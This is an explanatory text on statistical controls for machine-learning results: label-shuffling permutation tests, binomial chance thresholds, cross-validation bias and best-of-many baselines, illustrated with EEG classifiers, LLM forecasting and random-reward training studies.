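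For a model that starts from nothing, such as a decision tree, the copy should score at chance on average. A pretrained language model can do better than that. Extra training may teach it to finish its answers in the right format or to be less cautious, and neither requires a correct label. The control therefore splits the improvement into two parts:

- gain without true labels = control − starting model
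- gain from true labels = trained model − control

For scores where lower is better, such as the Brier score, the signs are reversed.

### Building the control

1. Scramble the labels among the training items, so that each class stays as common as before.
2. Rerun every step that used the labels, including feature selection, tuning and the decision when to stop training.
3. Score the copy with the same metric as the real model.
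4. Repeat with new scrambles and calculate the permutation p-value.

People often cut the second step short by scrambling the labels only for the final round of training. Suppose a dataset has 40 items and 5,000 yes-or-no features, all of them coin tosses. A researcher picks the feature that best matches the labels, and it agrees with 31 of the 40. If the researcher keeps that feature and scrambles the labels, it will match 31 or more only a few times in 10,000. That looks like strong evidence, but the best of 5,000 coin-toss features matches at least 31 labels about four times in five. If the researcher instead repeats the search for every scramble, it will usually turn up a feature just as good, so the p-value will be large, as it should be.

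Mohammadpour and Power (2026), in *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 14 people who imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, imagined singing, or rested. They trained a classifier to tell six such states apart, then reran the classification pipeline on shuffled labels. However, they had already settled on 25 features after trying seven numbers with the true labels. A strict control would repeat that choice for each shuffle. Omitting this step probably had little effect here, because accuracy levelled off at around 25 features.

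Researchers also have to decide whether to scramble the test labels. Scrambling every label tests whether the features and labels are related at all. Scrambling only the training labels measures how much the true ones added to the test score, which makes more sense for a pretrained model. But the control's score can then vary much more from one scramble to the next. If two classes form well-separated clusters, a classifier trained on scrambled labels may still draw its boundary between them and, by chance, get nearly every test item right or nearly every one wrong.

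### A forecasting model with randomised rankings

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used this control on two 14-billion-parameter language models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The models read news summaries about Polymarket questions, then wrote out their reasoning and gave a probability. The researchers collected two different forecasts for each of 9,427 training questions and ranked the one closer to the outcome higher, so if an event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. The researchers then trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-ranked text more likely and the lower-ranked text less likely.

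The control copies had the same training with randomised rankings. All the versions then forecast 2,300 later questions, with these Brier scores:

| Model | Before training | Control | Trained on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Phi-4 improved by 0.021, but a third of that gain (0.007) also appeared when it was trained on randomised rankings. DeepSeek gained nothing from randomised rankings. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 had more to learn from the news articles, even with randomised rankings, because its original training data ended much earlier than DeepSeek's.

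Less extreme forecasts could also explain the control's gain. Compared with the untrained Phi-4, the control had slightly fewer very bad scores (6.4% of questions above 0.5, down from 7.3%) and slightly fewer very good ones (20.4% below 0.05, down from 21%). Moving forecasts a little towards the middle would produce this pattern without any new knowledge.

The gain may also be noise. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the difference of 0.007 has a standard error of about 0.006, so the true gain could be zero or twice as large. A paired test would be more precise, but it would account only for chance variation in which questions were in the test. Turtel and colleagues trained one control per model, so we can't tell how much the score would change with another random ranking or another random order of the training examples. The same limitation applies to the trained models'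 leads over their controls, which have p-values of about 0.02. The leads are almost the same size, at 0.014 and 0.015, which is somewhat reassuring.

How the labels are randomised also matters. Turtel and colleagues describe their control both as having randomised rankings and as having randomised outcomes, which can be different things. If 70% of the training questions resolved "no", the true rankings put the lower forecast first in 70% of the pairs. Shuffling the outcomes among the questions preserves that 70%, but ranking each pair by coin toss reduces it to 50%. A model could then beat the coin-toss control just by learning that most questions resolve "no".

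Such a lesson would fit some of the results. After training on true outcomes, Phi-4 scored below 0.05 on 36% of questions, up from 21%, and above 0.5 on 8.9%, up from 7.3%. Better judgement about each question could explain this, but so could a general shift towards "no". Comparison with a base-rate forecast would help to distinguish these explanations, but Turtel and colleagues instead used 0.25 as the score of an ignorant forecaster. If fewer than 27% of the test questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of the base rate would have beaten both trained models.

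### Thousands of controls for a small model

When training takes little compute, researchers can run enough controls to see the range of scores that chance produces. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied this method to brain scans. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish 50 patients with Alzheimer's-type dementia from 50 healthy people of similar age by the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They measured its accuracy over 1,000 random splits of the scans into training and test sets. Then they scrambled the diagnoses 10,000 times and repeated the 1,000 splits for each scramble, which took ten million rounds of training for each combination of training and test size.

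With 40 training scans, the classifier was right about 71% of the time whether the test sets had 10, 20 or 40 scans, but the p-values were 0.17, 0.05 and 0.007 respectively. A classifier trained on scrambled diagnoses can easily get seven scans out of ten right by luck, but it is much less likely to get the same proportion right out of 40.

Golland and Fischl call this a weaker guarantee than a bound on the classifier's true accuracy. Their null hypothesis is that this type of classifier can't learn to predict the labels from these data. Rejecting it means the pattern in the scans is too strong to be luck. A doctor can't tell from that result how often the classifier would be right about other patients.

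A classifier can pass this test by using one informative feature and ignoring how the features relate to each other. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, therefore also studied a second test, which keeps the labels fixed and shuffles each feature separately among items of the same class. In a dataset of patients, for example, it would shuffle blood pressures among the ill patients and then shuffle their ages separately. This preserves each feature's relationship to the class but removes any connection between features within a class. The null hypothesis is that the classifier does not benefit from such connections.

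Three simple datasets show how the tests differ. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier on a large dataset with two equally common classes, before and after each kind of shuffle.

| Dataset | Real data | Labels shuffled | Features shuffled within class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class is "yes" if exactly one of two features is on | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Three features, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 90% | 50% | 90% |
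| One feature that is right 80% of the time, copied three times | 80% | 50% | 90% |

All three datasets pass the label test, but only the first passes the second test. In the third, the shuffled data are easier to classify than the real data, because the shuffle turns three copies of one clue into three separate clues. An accurate classifier can therefore have a large p-value on the second test. Such a p-value suggests that a simpler model that weighs each feature separately might do as well. In experiments on real and synthetic data, Ojala and Garriga found that the second test clearly showed whether a classifier was using the connections between features.

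### Random labels for probes

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks need a different kind of randomisation. They often train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe is accurate, the network may represent that property, or the probe may have learned it from the labels. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this debate to Hewitt and Liang, who asked in 2019, "has the probe just learned the task?"

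Hewitt and Liang's solution was a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. They called the difference between the real and control accuracies selectivity. Suppose one probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a smaller one gets 94% and 65%. The second is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is 29 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

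The control works only if every appearance of a word has the same random label. If each appearance were labelled independently, nothing a probe memorised in training would help on the test, and every probe would score at chance. The control could then not detect a probe that succeeds by memorising words.

Mao and colleagues argue that the same problem has returned with newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. A comparable control would be to train an autoencoder on a network with random weights. If its features were just as interpretable, interpretability alone would be poor evidence that the trained network had learned the concepts its features seem to represent.

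### When random rewards raise scores

Training on randomised labels can produce a large improvement. Developers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them against the known solution, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a coin toss. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution produced a gain of 24.1 points.

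Random rewards seem to provide almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards do, but that share depends on the model's score before training. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4%. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, notes that critics put the figure at 64.3%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template, the standard layout for prompts, sharply lowers the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. If the model starts at 64.3% and the final scores stay the same, the gains shrink to 6.5 points for random rewards and 14.2 for correct ones, so random rewards provide less than half. The difference between the two gains is 7.7 points either way. That difference is therefore safer to report than the gain over the starting model, because a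 badly measured starting score can't inflate it.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 35.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

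Random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards worked clearly better than the other kinds on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's training cutoff. The other kinds of reward changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how random rewards can strengthen a useful behaviour. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. This may favour whatever the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, their main runs showed no similar gain, though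 performance in other runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. They also warn that gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so a reward assigned by coin toss goes to a wrong answer less often.

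Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and tried to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

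Mao and colleagues have since found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. They trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Neither correct nor random rewards helped versions saved near the start. For the version saved at the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. For a version saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

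They also trained these last two versions on identical answers with identical coin tosses. With one set of answers, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points, versus 0.6 for the earlier one. With the other set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had neither real questions nor correct rewards to learn from, so the training must have brought out something it could already do.

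These experiments also show that a single control run can mislead. The average gain of 26.8 points came from eight runs. Four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four gained roughly nothing on average. Someone who trained only one control could have concluded that random rewards were useless or that they added 50 points. Across twelve saved versions from this later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Turtel and colleagues used a different training method, which may be much more stable, but they trained only one control per model, which is too few to confirm that.

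Choosing the best of several control runs creates the opposite problem. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, as long as nobody uses the correct answers to choose a run or decide when to stop it. Picking the run with the highest accuracy breaks that condition, so the paper's average scores are better evidence of what random rewards do than its maximum scores.

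### Turning the controls into a p-value

With many shuffled controls, the p-value should come from counting how many of them reach the real score. Mohammadpour and Power instead compared each participant's real accuracy with the shuffled accuracies in a paired t-test, and reported p < 0.001 for all 14 people. This test checks whether the real score differs from the average shuffled score. Adding shuffles makes the estimate of that average more precise, so with enough of them even a tiny difference becomes significant.

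Suppose a model scores 55%, and copies retrained on scrambled labels average 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The real score is 1.25 standard deviations above the average, and about 11% of scrambled copies would do at least as well. The middle column below gives the p-value from a t-test against the average, which divides the standard deviation by √B, where B is the number of scrambled copies. The last column treats the real score as one more draw from the same distribution, which multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/B).

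| Scrambles (B) | t-test against the average | Real score as one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.12 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.11 |

For most participants in the singing study, the conclusion would probably hold under a proper count. Average accuracy was about 60%, and chance for six equally common classes is 16.7%. With 420 trials, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is about 1.8 points, so even someone who scored 25% would be well above chance. But average accuracy with shuffled labels was 16.7% for one version of the singing task and 19.6% for the other, although both had six classes with the same number of trials. A shuffled average above chance can be a sign that the test labels leaked into some step, or it may be a reporting error.

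Large models create the opposite problem, because each scramble requires another training run. Five controls can't give a permutation p-value below 1/6, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. The formula in the last column of the table can give a lower p-value with few controls, but it assumes that their scores follow a bell curve. That assumption failed badly in the OLMo-2 runs, where half gained about 50 points and the rest gained almost nothing. With only a few controls, it is better to report every score.

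Repeating the shuffle more times doesn't help if the labels are linked in time. du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, looked for signs of awareness in patients who could respond barely or not at all. Each assessment run had six blocks of 15 trials, and patients imagined one movement throughout a block, then switched to another for the next. EEG signals can drift over a 17-minute run, for instance as a patient becomes drowsy. If trials from the same block end up in both the training and test sets, a classifier can use the drift to identify the block and get the label right without detecting any imagined movement.

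Scrambling the labels trial by trial would hide this problem. Neighbouring trials would no longer share a label, so classifiers trained on the scrambled labels couldn't use the drift and would score about 50%. The real classifier would beat them easily, even if the patient had imagined nothing. A fairer scramble moves whole blocks, but six blocks with three of each movement can be arranged in only 20 ways. Swapping the names of the two movements usually leaves the accuracy unchanged, so at least two of the 20 arrangements match the real score and the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Du Bois and colleagues used a better design in their later training runs, presenting the two movements in random order.

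## How large a lead could be luck: small test sets, cross-validation and repeated tries

Shuffling and retraining estimates by simulation how well a worthless model can score. For accuracy on a fresh test set, a formula gives the answer directly. The formula no longer holds when researchers use cross-validation or report the best of many tries, and they often do both when data are scarce.

### The binomial threshold

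Suppose someone guesses the answers to n independent items and has a probability p of getting each one right. The number of correct guesses follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of getting z or more right is

P(z) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from z to n.

With c equally common classes, p is 1/c. The threshold at the 0.05 level is the lowest score that a guesser exceeds no more than 5% of the time. With 200 items and two classes, a guesser gets more than 111 right 5.2% of the time and more than 112 right 3.8% of the time. The threshold is 112, or 56%, so a model needs at least 113 correct answers to pass it.

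Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, calculated such thresholds for researchers who try to read mental states from brain signals, often with small test sets. For two balanced classes, the thresholds include:

| Items | 0.05 level | 0.01 level | 0.001 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 80 | 58.75% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 65% |
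| 200 | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 57% |

At the 0.05 level, the margin above p is roughly 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n), so halving it requires four times as many items.

Combrisson and Jerbi also trained three standard classifiers on 100 datasets of pure noise, each divided into arbitrary classes. With fewer than 100 items, some classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two classes and 50% on four. They got similar results with real brain recordings when they used only data from before a stimulus appeared, which could not contain any response to it.

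The formula works for any guesser whose accuracy is known, including the majority baseline. If 60% of share prices rise, p is 0.6 and the threshold for 200 items is 65.5% instead of 56%. Changing the baseline can reverse a conclusion. The early stock-forecasting result that Cheung re-examined was about 80% on about 45 test windows, or 36 correct answers. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in 30,000 tries. But prices rose in 70.4% of the windows in Cheung's larger reconstruction, and at that rate someone who always predicted "up" would get 36 or more right about one time in ten. Share prices often rise together, so the true chance is probably higher.

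This version of the test treats the majority share as a known constant. When the model and the baseline answer the same items, a paired test makes better use of the data.

### How many items it takes

A model can have real skill and still miss the threshold. The power of a test is the probability that a model with a given true accuracy will pass. For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of items needed to distinguish a true accuracy p₁ from a baseline p₀ is about

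n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| True accuracy, against a baseline of 50% | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 40 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 53% | about 1,700 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

A true accuracy of 53% could be valuable to someone who trades shares every day, but a test with 200 items would usually not detect it. Failing to pass the threshold on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a model has no skill.

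Small test sets also exaggerate the accuracy of the models that pass. With 40 items, a model needs 26 correct answers, or 65%, to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 60% does this about 32% of the time, and when it does, it scores 69% on average. If journals publish only significant results, the published scores for such a model will overstate its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average.

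*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) discusses earlier research indicating that small brain imaging studies may report higher accuracies than large ones. That research attributes the difference to the greater variety of people in large samples, which makes classification harder. Luck combined with selective publication would produce the same pattern, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

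### Why cross-validation breaks the formula

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation so that they can test on every item. They divide the items into k groups, called folds, train on all but one fold, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single item.

In cross-validation, the n results depend on one another because each item helps to train the classifiers that predict the other items. Suppose that in 100 recordings of pure noise, one feature happens to be higher in class A. Nearly every training set contains this chance difference, and the held-out items tend to show it too, so the classifiers may score well above 50%. New recordings would not share the difference. In other noise datasets, the same dependence produces scores well below 50%, so cross-validated scores can vary more than the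 results of n independent coin tosses.

Repeating the cross-validation with new folds gives each item several predictions from different classifiers, and averaging over them removes some of the luck.

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues measured both effects in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (2014). They generated 10,000 noise datasets for each of several sizes, from 30 to 100 items, and counted how many results were significant at the 0.05 level. With a valid test, about 5% should be significant.

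| Cross-validation | Passed the binomial test | Passed a permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8–10% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The permutation test retrained the classifier on scrambled labels using the same folds, so the same dependence affected its scores. When the researchers instead trained on one noise dataset and tested on a separate one, the scores followed the binomial distribution.

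The error also depends on the classifier and the number of features, so no simple adjustment to the binomial threshold would fix the problem. In leave-one-out testing of a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, 13% of results on noise passed the binomial test when there were 40 features and 2% when there were 10,000.

The choice of test can affect a diagnosis. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 16 patients with severe brain injuries who could not reliably respond to their doctors. The patients heard four words repeatedly and were asked to count one of them, and a classifier tried to identify the counted word from their EEG. A patient who can follow such an instruction is not in a vegetative state. Each patient had only 14 trials, with a one in four chance of guessing the word correctly on each. The classifier was right on 7 trials for two patients and on 8 for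 a third. All three results pass the binomial test, because guessing gets 7 or more trials right only 3.8% of the time.

In the permutation test, the p-values for these three patients were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only one was significant. With two-fold cross-validation instead of leave-one-out, the accuracies dropped from 50%, 50% and 57% to 6%, 31% and 39%, although the third patient's result remained just significant (p = 0.046). That is still weak evidence, because 16 tests at the 0.05 level will produce at least one false positive more than half the time. After the researchers corrected for the number of patients, none of the results was significant.

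The binomial test can also be too strict. In a second reanalysis, the researchers used brain scans to distinguish 14 people with Parkinson's disease from 15 healthy people. An accuracy of 62% was significant in the permutation test but was below the binomial test's threshold of 66%.

The two methods can give different thresholds for the same test. Alonso-Vázquez, Mendoza-Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *From pronounced to imagined*, recorded the EEG of 24 people who imagined saying Spanish words. With 80 trials for each pair of words, the binomial threshold was 58.75%. Retraining the neural network 500 times on scrambled labels gave a stricter threshold of 64.10%, which the researchers used. A network trained on imagined speech averaged 62.5% at telling "no" from "agua", above the binomial threshold but below the stricter one. The thresholds may differ partly because the researchers scrambled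 only the training labels, which can make control scores more variable.

Combrisson and Jerbi, by contrast, found that the two methods gave similar thresholds on their noise data. They suggest running both on part of the data to see whether the formula is accurate enough. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the permutation test is more reliable when the two disagree.

A worse mistake is to count repeated tests of the same items as new items. If someone tests 200 items ten times each and enters n = 2,000 into the formula, the threshold drops from 56% to about 51.9%. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* gives an example with simulated brain scans. When each of 15 test blocks was counted once, a binomial test found nothing significant in 1,000 noise datasets, where about 50 false positives would be normal. That test looked too cautious, but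 counting ten repeated tests of each block as separate trials greatly overstated the significance.

### Scores below chance

Cross-validation can push a score far below chance without any error in the code. Suppose a researcher has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and tests on each example in turn after training on the other 99. When the left-out example is positive, 49 positives and 50 negatives remain, so the majority baseline predicts "negative". When it is negative, the baseline predicts "positive". The baseline is wrong all 100 times, so its accuracy is 0% instead of 50%, as *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* points out.

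The base-rate forecast has the same problem, but how much it matters depends on the metric. The forecast is 49/99 for each positive and 50/99 for each negative, so every positive ranks below every negative and the AUROC is 0. The Brier score is 0.255, barely worse than the usual 0.25. A model that far outscores this baseline on accuracy or AUROC may have learned nothing.

Stratified folds prevent this failure because each has nearly the same mix of classes as the full dataset. Each fold must be large enough to hold that mix, which rules out leave-one-out.

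A weaker version of the problem can affect ordinary classifiers. Leaving an item out moves its class's average slightly away from it, so a classifier that has only noise to learn from will tend to put the item in the other class. This may explain why, in the Parkinson's data, the classifier was only 14% accurate (about 4 people out of 29) when it used scans of people imagining that they were standing still. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly about once in 20,000 tries.

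Reversing a model's predictions would turn a score of 14% into 86%, but the decision to reverse them has to come from the training data. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports models that scored well above 50% in training but below 50% on test data. Nobody could have known to reverse those forecasts before seeing the outcomes, so the study treats them as having no skill.

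That conclusion is right for a forecaster, but a score far below chance on a large, separate test set also needs an explanation. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* (Mari, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to tell from EEG whether people were looking at a painful scene, such as a knife about to cut a finger, or a harmless version of it. The model's accuracy was 80% in cross-validation on 40 people, 51% when 25 of them returned at least 12 weeks later, and 28% on 51 new people.

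The new people supplied more than 6,000 test trials, far too many for 28% to be bad luck. Something must have been related to the labels in opposite directions in the two groups. One possible cause is that the researchers replaced extreme values with estimates from neighbouring trials of the same condition, which may have let information about the labels into the features.

### A pain classifier on new recordings

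The same laboratory then tried a task that demanded more attention. In *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (Mari, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 62 people judged whether each picture showed pain. At least six weeks later, 27 of them returned for a second session. The researchers used this session only for testing and calculated a binomial threshold for each person, usually between 55% and 58%.

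| Task | Cross-validation | Second session | People above their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or scene | 78% | 66.1% | 24 of 27 |
| Pain or no pain, scenes | 61% | 50.3% | 2 of 27 |
| Pain or no pain, faces | 67% | 52.8% | 3 of 27 |

Luck alone would put one or two of the 27 people above the threshold, so the pain models were of no use for individuals. The model that distinguished faces from scenes worked for nearly everyone, so a general fault in the recordings is unlikely to explain the pain models' failure.

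The paper misleadingly describes the pain models' average results as significantly lower than chance. It compares the averages with the thresholds for single people instead of with 50%. An average over 27 people varies much less than one person's score, so it needs a lower threshold. The average of 52.8% for faces has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which puts it more than three standard errors above 50%. The average AUROC was 0.55 for both faces and scenes, about four standard errors above 0.5. The models had probably learned something, though far too little to classify one person's trials reliably.

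The decline from 67% to 52.8% has several possible causes. One is that people's brain signals may have changed between the sessions. Another is that the researchers chose the features and settings by their cross-validated accuracy, after trying up to 100 sets of features and then up to 10,000 combinations of settings for each task. The reported accuracy is that of the highest-scoring combination, and which combination scores highest depends partly on luck.

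Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, isolated this effect by tuning classifiers on data with no real difference between the classes, so any apparent skill had to be false. One remedy is nested cross-validation, which Cantrell and colleagues used to exclude the held-out families from tuning.

### The best of many random guessers

If researchers report the best of t tries, the fair comparison is with the best of t random guessers. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived this baseline for language models, where people often try many prompts and keep the highest-scoring one.

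Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best score is exactly k is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, and the expected maximum accuracy is

(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], with k running from 0 to n.

For 100 items, two classes and 10 tries, Yauney and Mimno give 0.575 (a more exact calculation gives 0.577). Other values, from a close approximation, show how quickly the baseline rises on small sets:

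| Items | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| 200 | 50% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52.4% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Beating the expected maximum is only a first hurdle. The best of ten guessers gets 58 or more out of 100 right about half the time, so a winning prompt with 58% is unremarkable. To get a p-value, let p be the probability that a single guesser does at least as well as the winner. The probability that the best of t guessers does so is

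1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and guessing gets each one right half the time. A model tested once needs at least 59 correct answers for the probability of scoring that high by luck to be below 0.05. With ten tries, keeping the probability that at least one succeeds by luck below 0.05 requires a probability below about 0.005 for each try, which takes at least 64 correct answers.

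The Bonferroni correction is a simpler version that divides the significance level by the number of tests. Höller, Thomschewski and colleagues (2018), in *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, tested their classifiers against the share of the largest class. Correcting for 14 comparisons raised their threshold from 55.66% to 58.43%. Both figures correspond to about 300 items, because the researchers cut each of 50 six-second trials into six pieces. Pieces of the same trial are unlikely to be independent, so even the corrected threshold may be too low.

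### What the stronger baseline changes

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to make them weaker, on 16 tasks with at most 200 items each. They gave the models one, two or four worked examples, making 288 experiments, and tried up to 200 different choices of examples in each. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 experiments but beat the maximum baseline in only 199. In the other 56, or 22% of the apparent successes, the best prompt scored no better than the best of the same number of random guessers would on average.

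Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 cases, and for many tasks the two baselines never disagreed. The correction matters most when models are weak, test sets are small and people try many prompts. Yauney and Mimno also reanalysed a study that tested 11 models on 15 harder tasks with 10 wordings of the instructions. Only 5 of the 152 apparent successes disappeared after the correction.

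They then checked whether the stronger baseline helps to predict results on held-out items. They split each task at random, chose the best prompt on three quarters of the items, and tested it on the rest. The winning prompt scored above chance on the held-out items 73% of the time. The researchers used each baseline to predict when this would happen:

| Prediction rule | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
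| Winner beat the ordinary baseline | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Winner beat the maximum baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The ordinary baseline is slightly more accurate than the maximum baseline but has a much lower AUROC. For yes-or-no predictions, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so we can estimate how often each rule is right on successes and on failures. The ordinary baseline predicts success for nearly all the prompts that succeed, but also for about two thirds of those that fail. The maximum baseline predicts success for fewer than a fifth of the failures, but it misses about 22% of the successes. It is the better choice when false successes do a lot of harm, for instance when each check uses up part of a scarce test set.

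The maximum baseline helps only by setting a higher threshold, and does not rank the prompts any better. When Yauney and Mimno replaced the yes-or-no rules with the probability that a random guesser would score lower, both baselines gave the same ranking and an AUROC of 0.90.

The baseline also assumes that the guessers choose each class equally often, so the majority baseline is still needed when one class is more common.

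Calculating the correction requires the number of tries, which researchers rarely report. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on prompting with examples, chosen at random from a 2023 conference. Six used several prompts, three said they reported the best score, and only one of these said how many times it had used the validation set.

### When the tries are related

Two versions of a model usually get many of the same items right, so trying ten versions gives fewer than ten independent chances of a lucky score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the best version's expected lead over chance is multiplied by about √(1 − ρ). For 100 items and 10 tries, the expected best score falls from 57.7% to 55.4% when ρ = 0.5 and to 52.4% when ρ = 0.9. The formula for independent guessers is then too strict, and a model that falls slightly short of it may still be better than chance. Yauney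 and Mimno leave the effect of dependence on significance tests to future work.

Shuffling the outcomes can account for the correlation between the versions' scores without estimating it. The researcher keeps every version's predictions, shuffles the outcomes, scores all the versions against the shuffled outcomes and records the best score. Repeating this several thousand times shows how high the best score gets by luck. Each shuffle applies to all the versions, so versions with similar predictions still get similar scores.

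This works only if nobody used the outcomes to create the versions. If people use earlier scores to design the next try, the best score can be much higher than either method predicts. Suppose someone writes 101 random lists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and submits each list for a score. They reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 101 lists on each question. The vote will be right on about 79% of the questions, even though every list was random. The best of 101 independent guessers would average only about 62.5%. Without feedback, the same procedure would average 50% on new questions.

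Prompt engineers who keep improving a prompt against the same test questions do a milder version of this. No formula based on the number of tries can fully correct for it, so the surest check is to freeze the model and test it once on unused items. The ordinary binomial threshold then applies again.

### Forecasts and trading rules

White's Reality Check, published by the economist Hal White in 2000, makes this kind of correction when researchers try many forecasting models on the same stretch of history. The researcher calculates how much each model's average daily error improves on a benchmark's and tests the largest improvement. To find out how large it could be by luck, the researcher resamples the days many times, drawing them in blocks to preserve the links between neighbouring days and using the same days for every model to preserve the correlation between models. In each resample,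 the researcher subtracts each model's original improvement from its resampled one and records the largest difference. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this difference is at least as large as the best original improvement. The test treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding some terrible, erratic models can hide a good one. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement divides each improvement by its standard error and stops models that are clearly worse than the benchmark from raising the threshold for significance. With 1,000 days of data, "clearly worse" means worse by at least about two standard errors.

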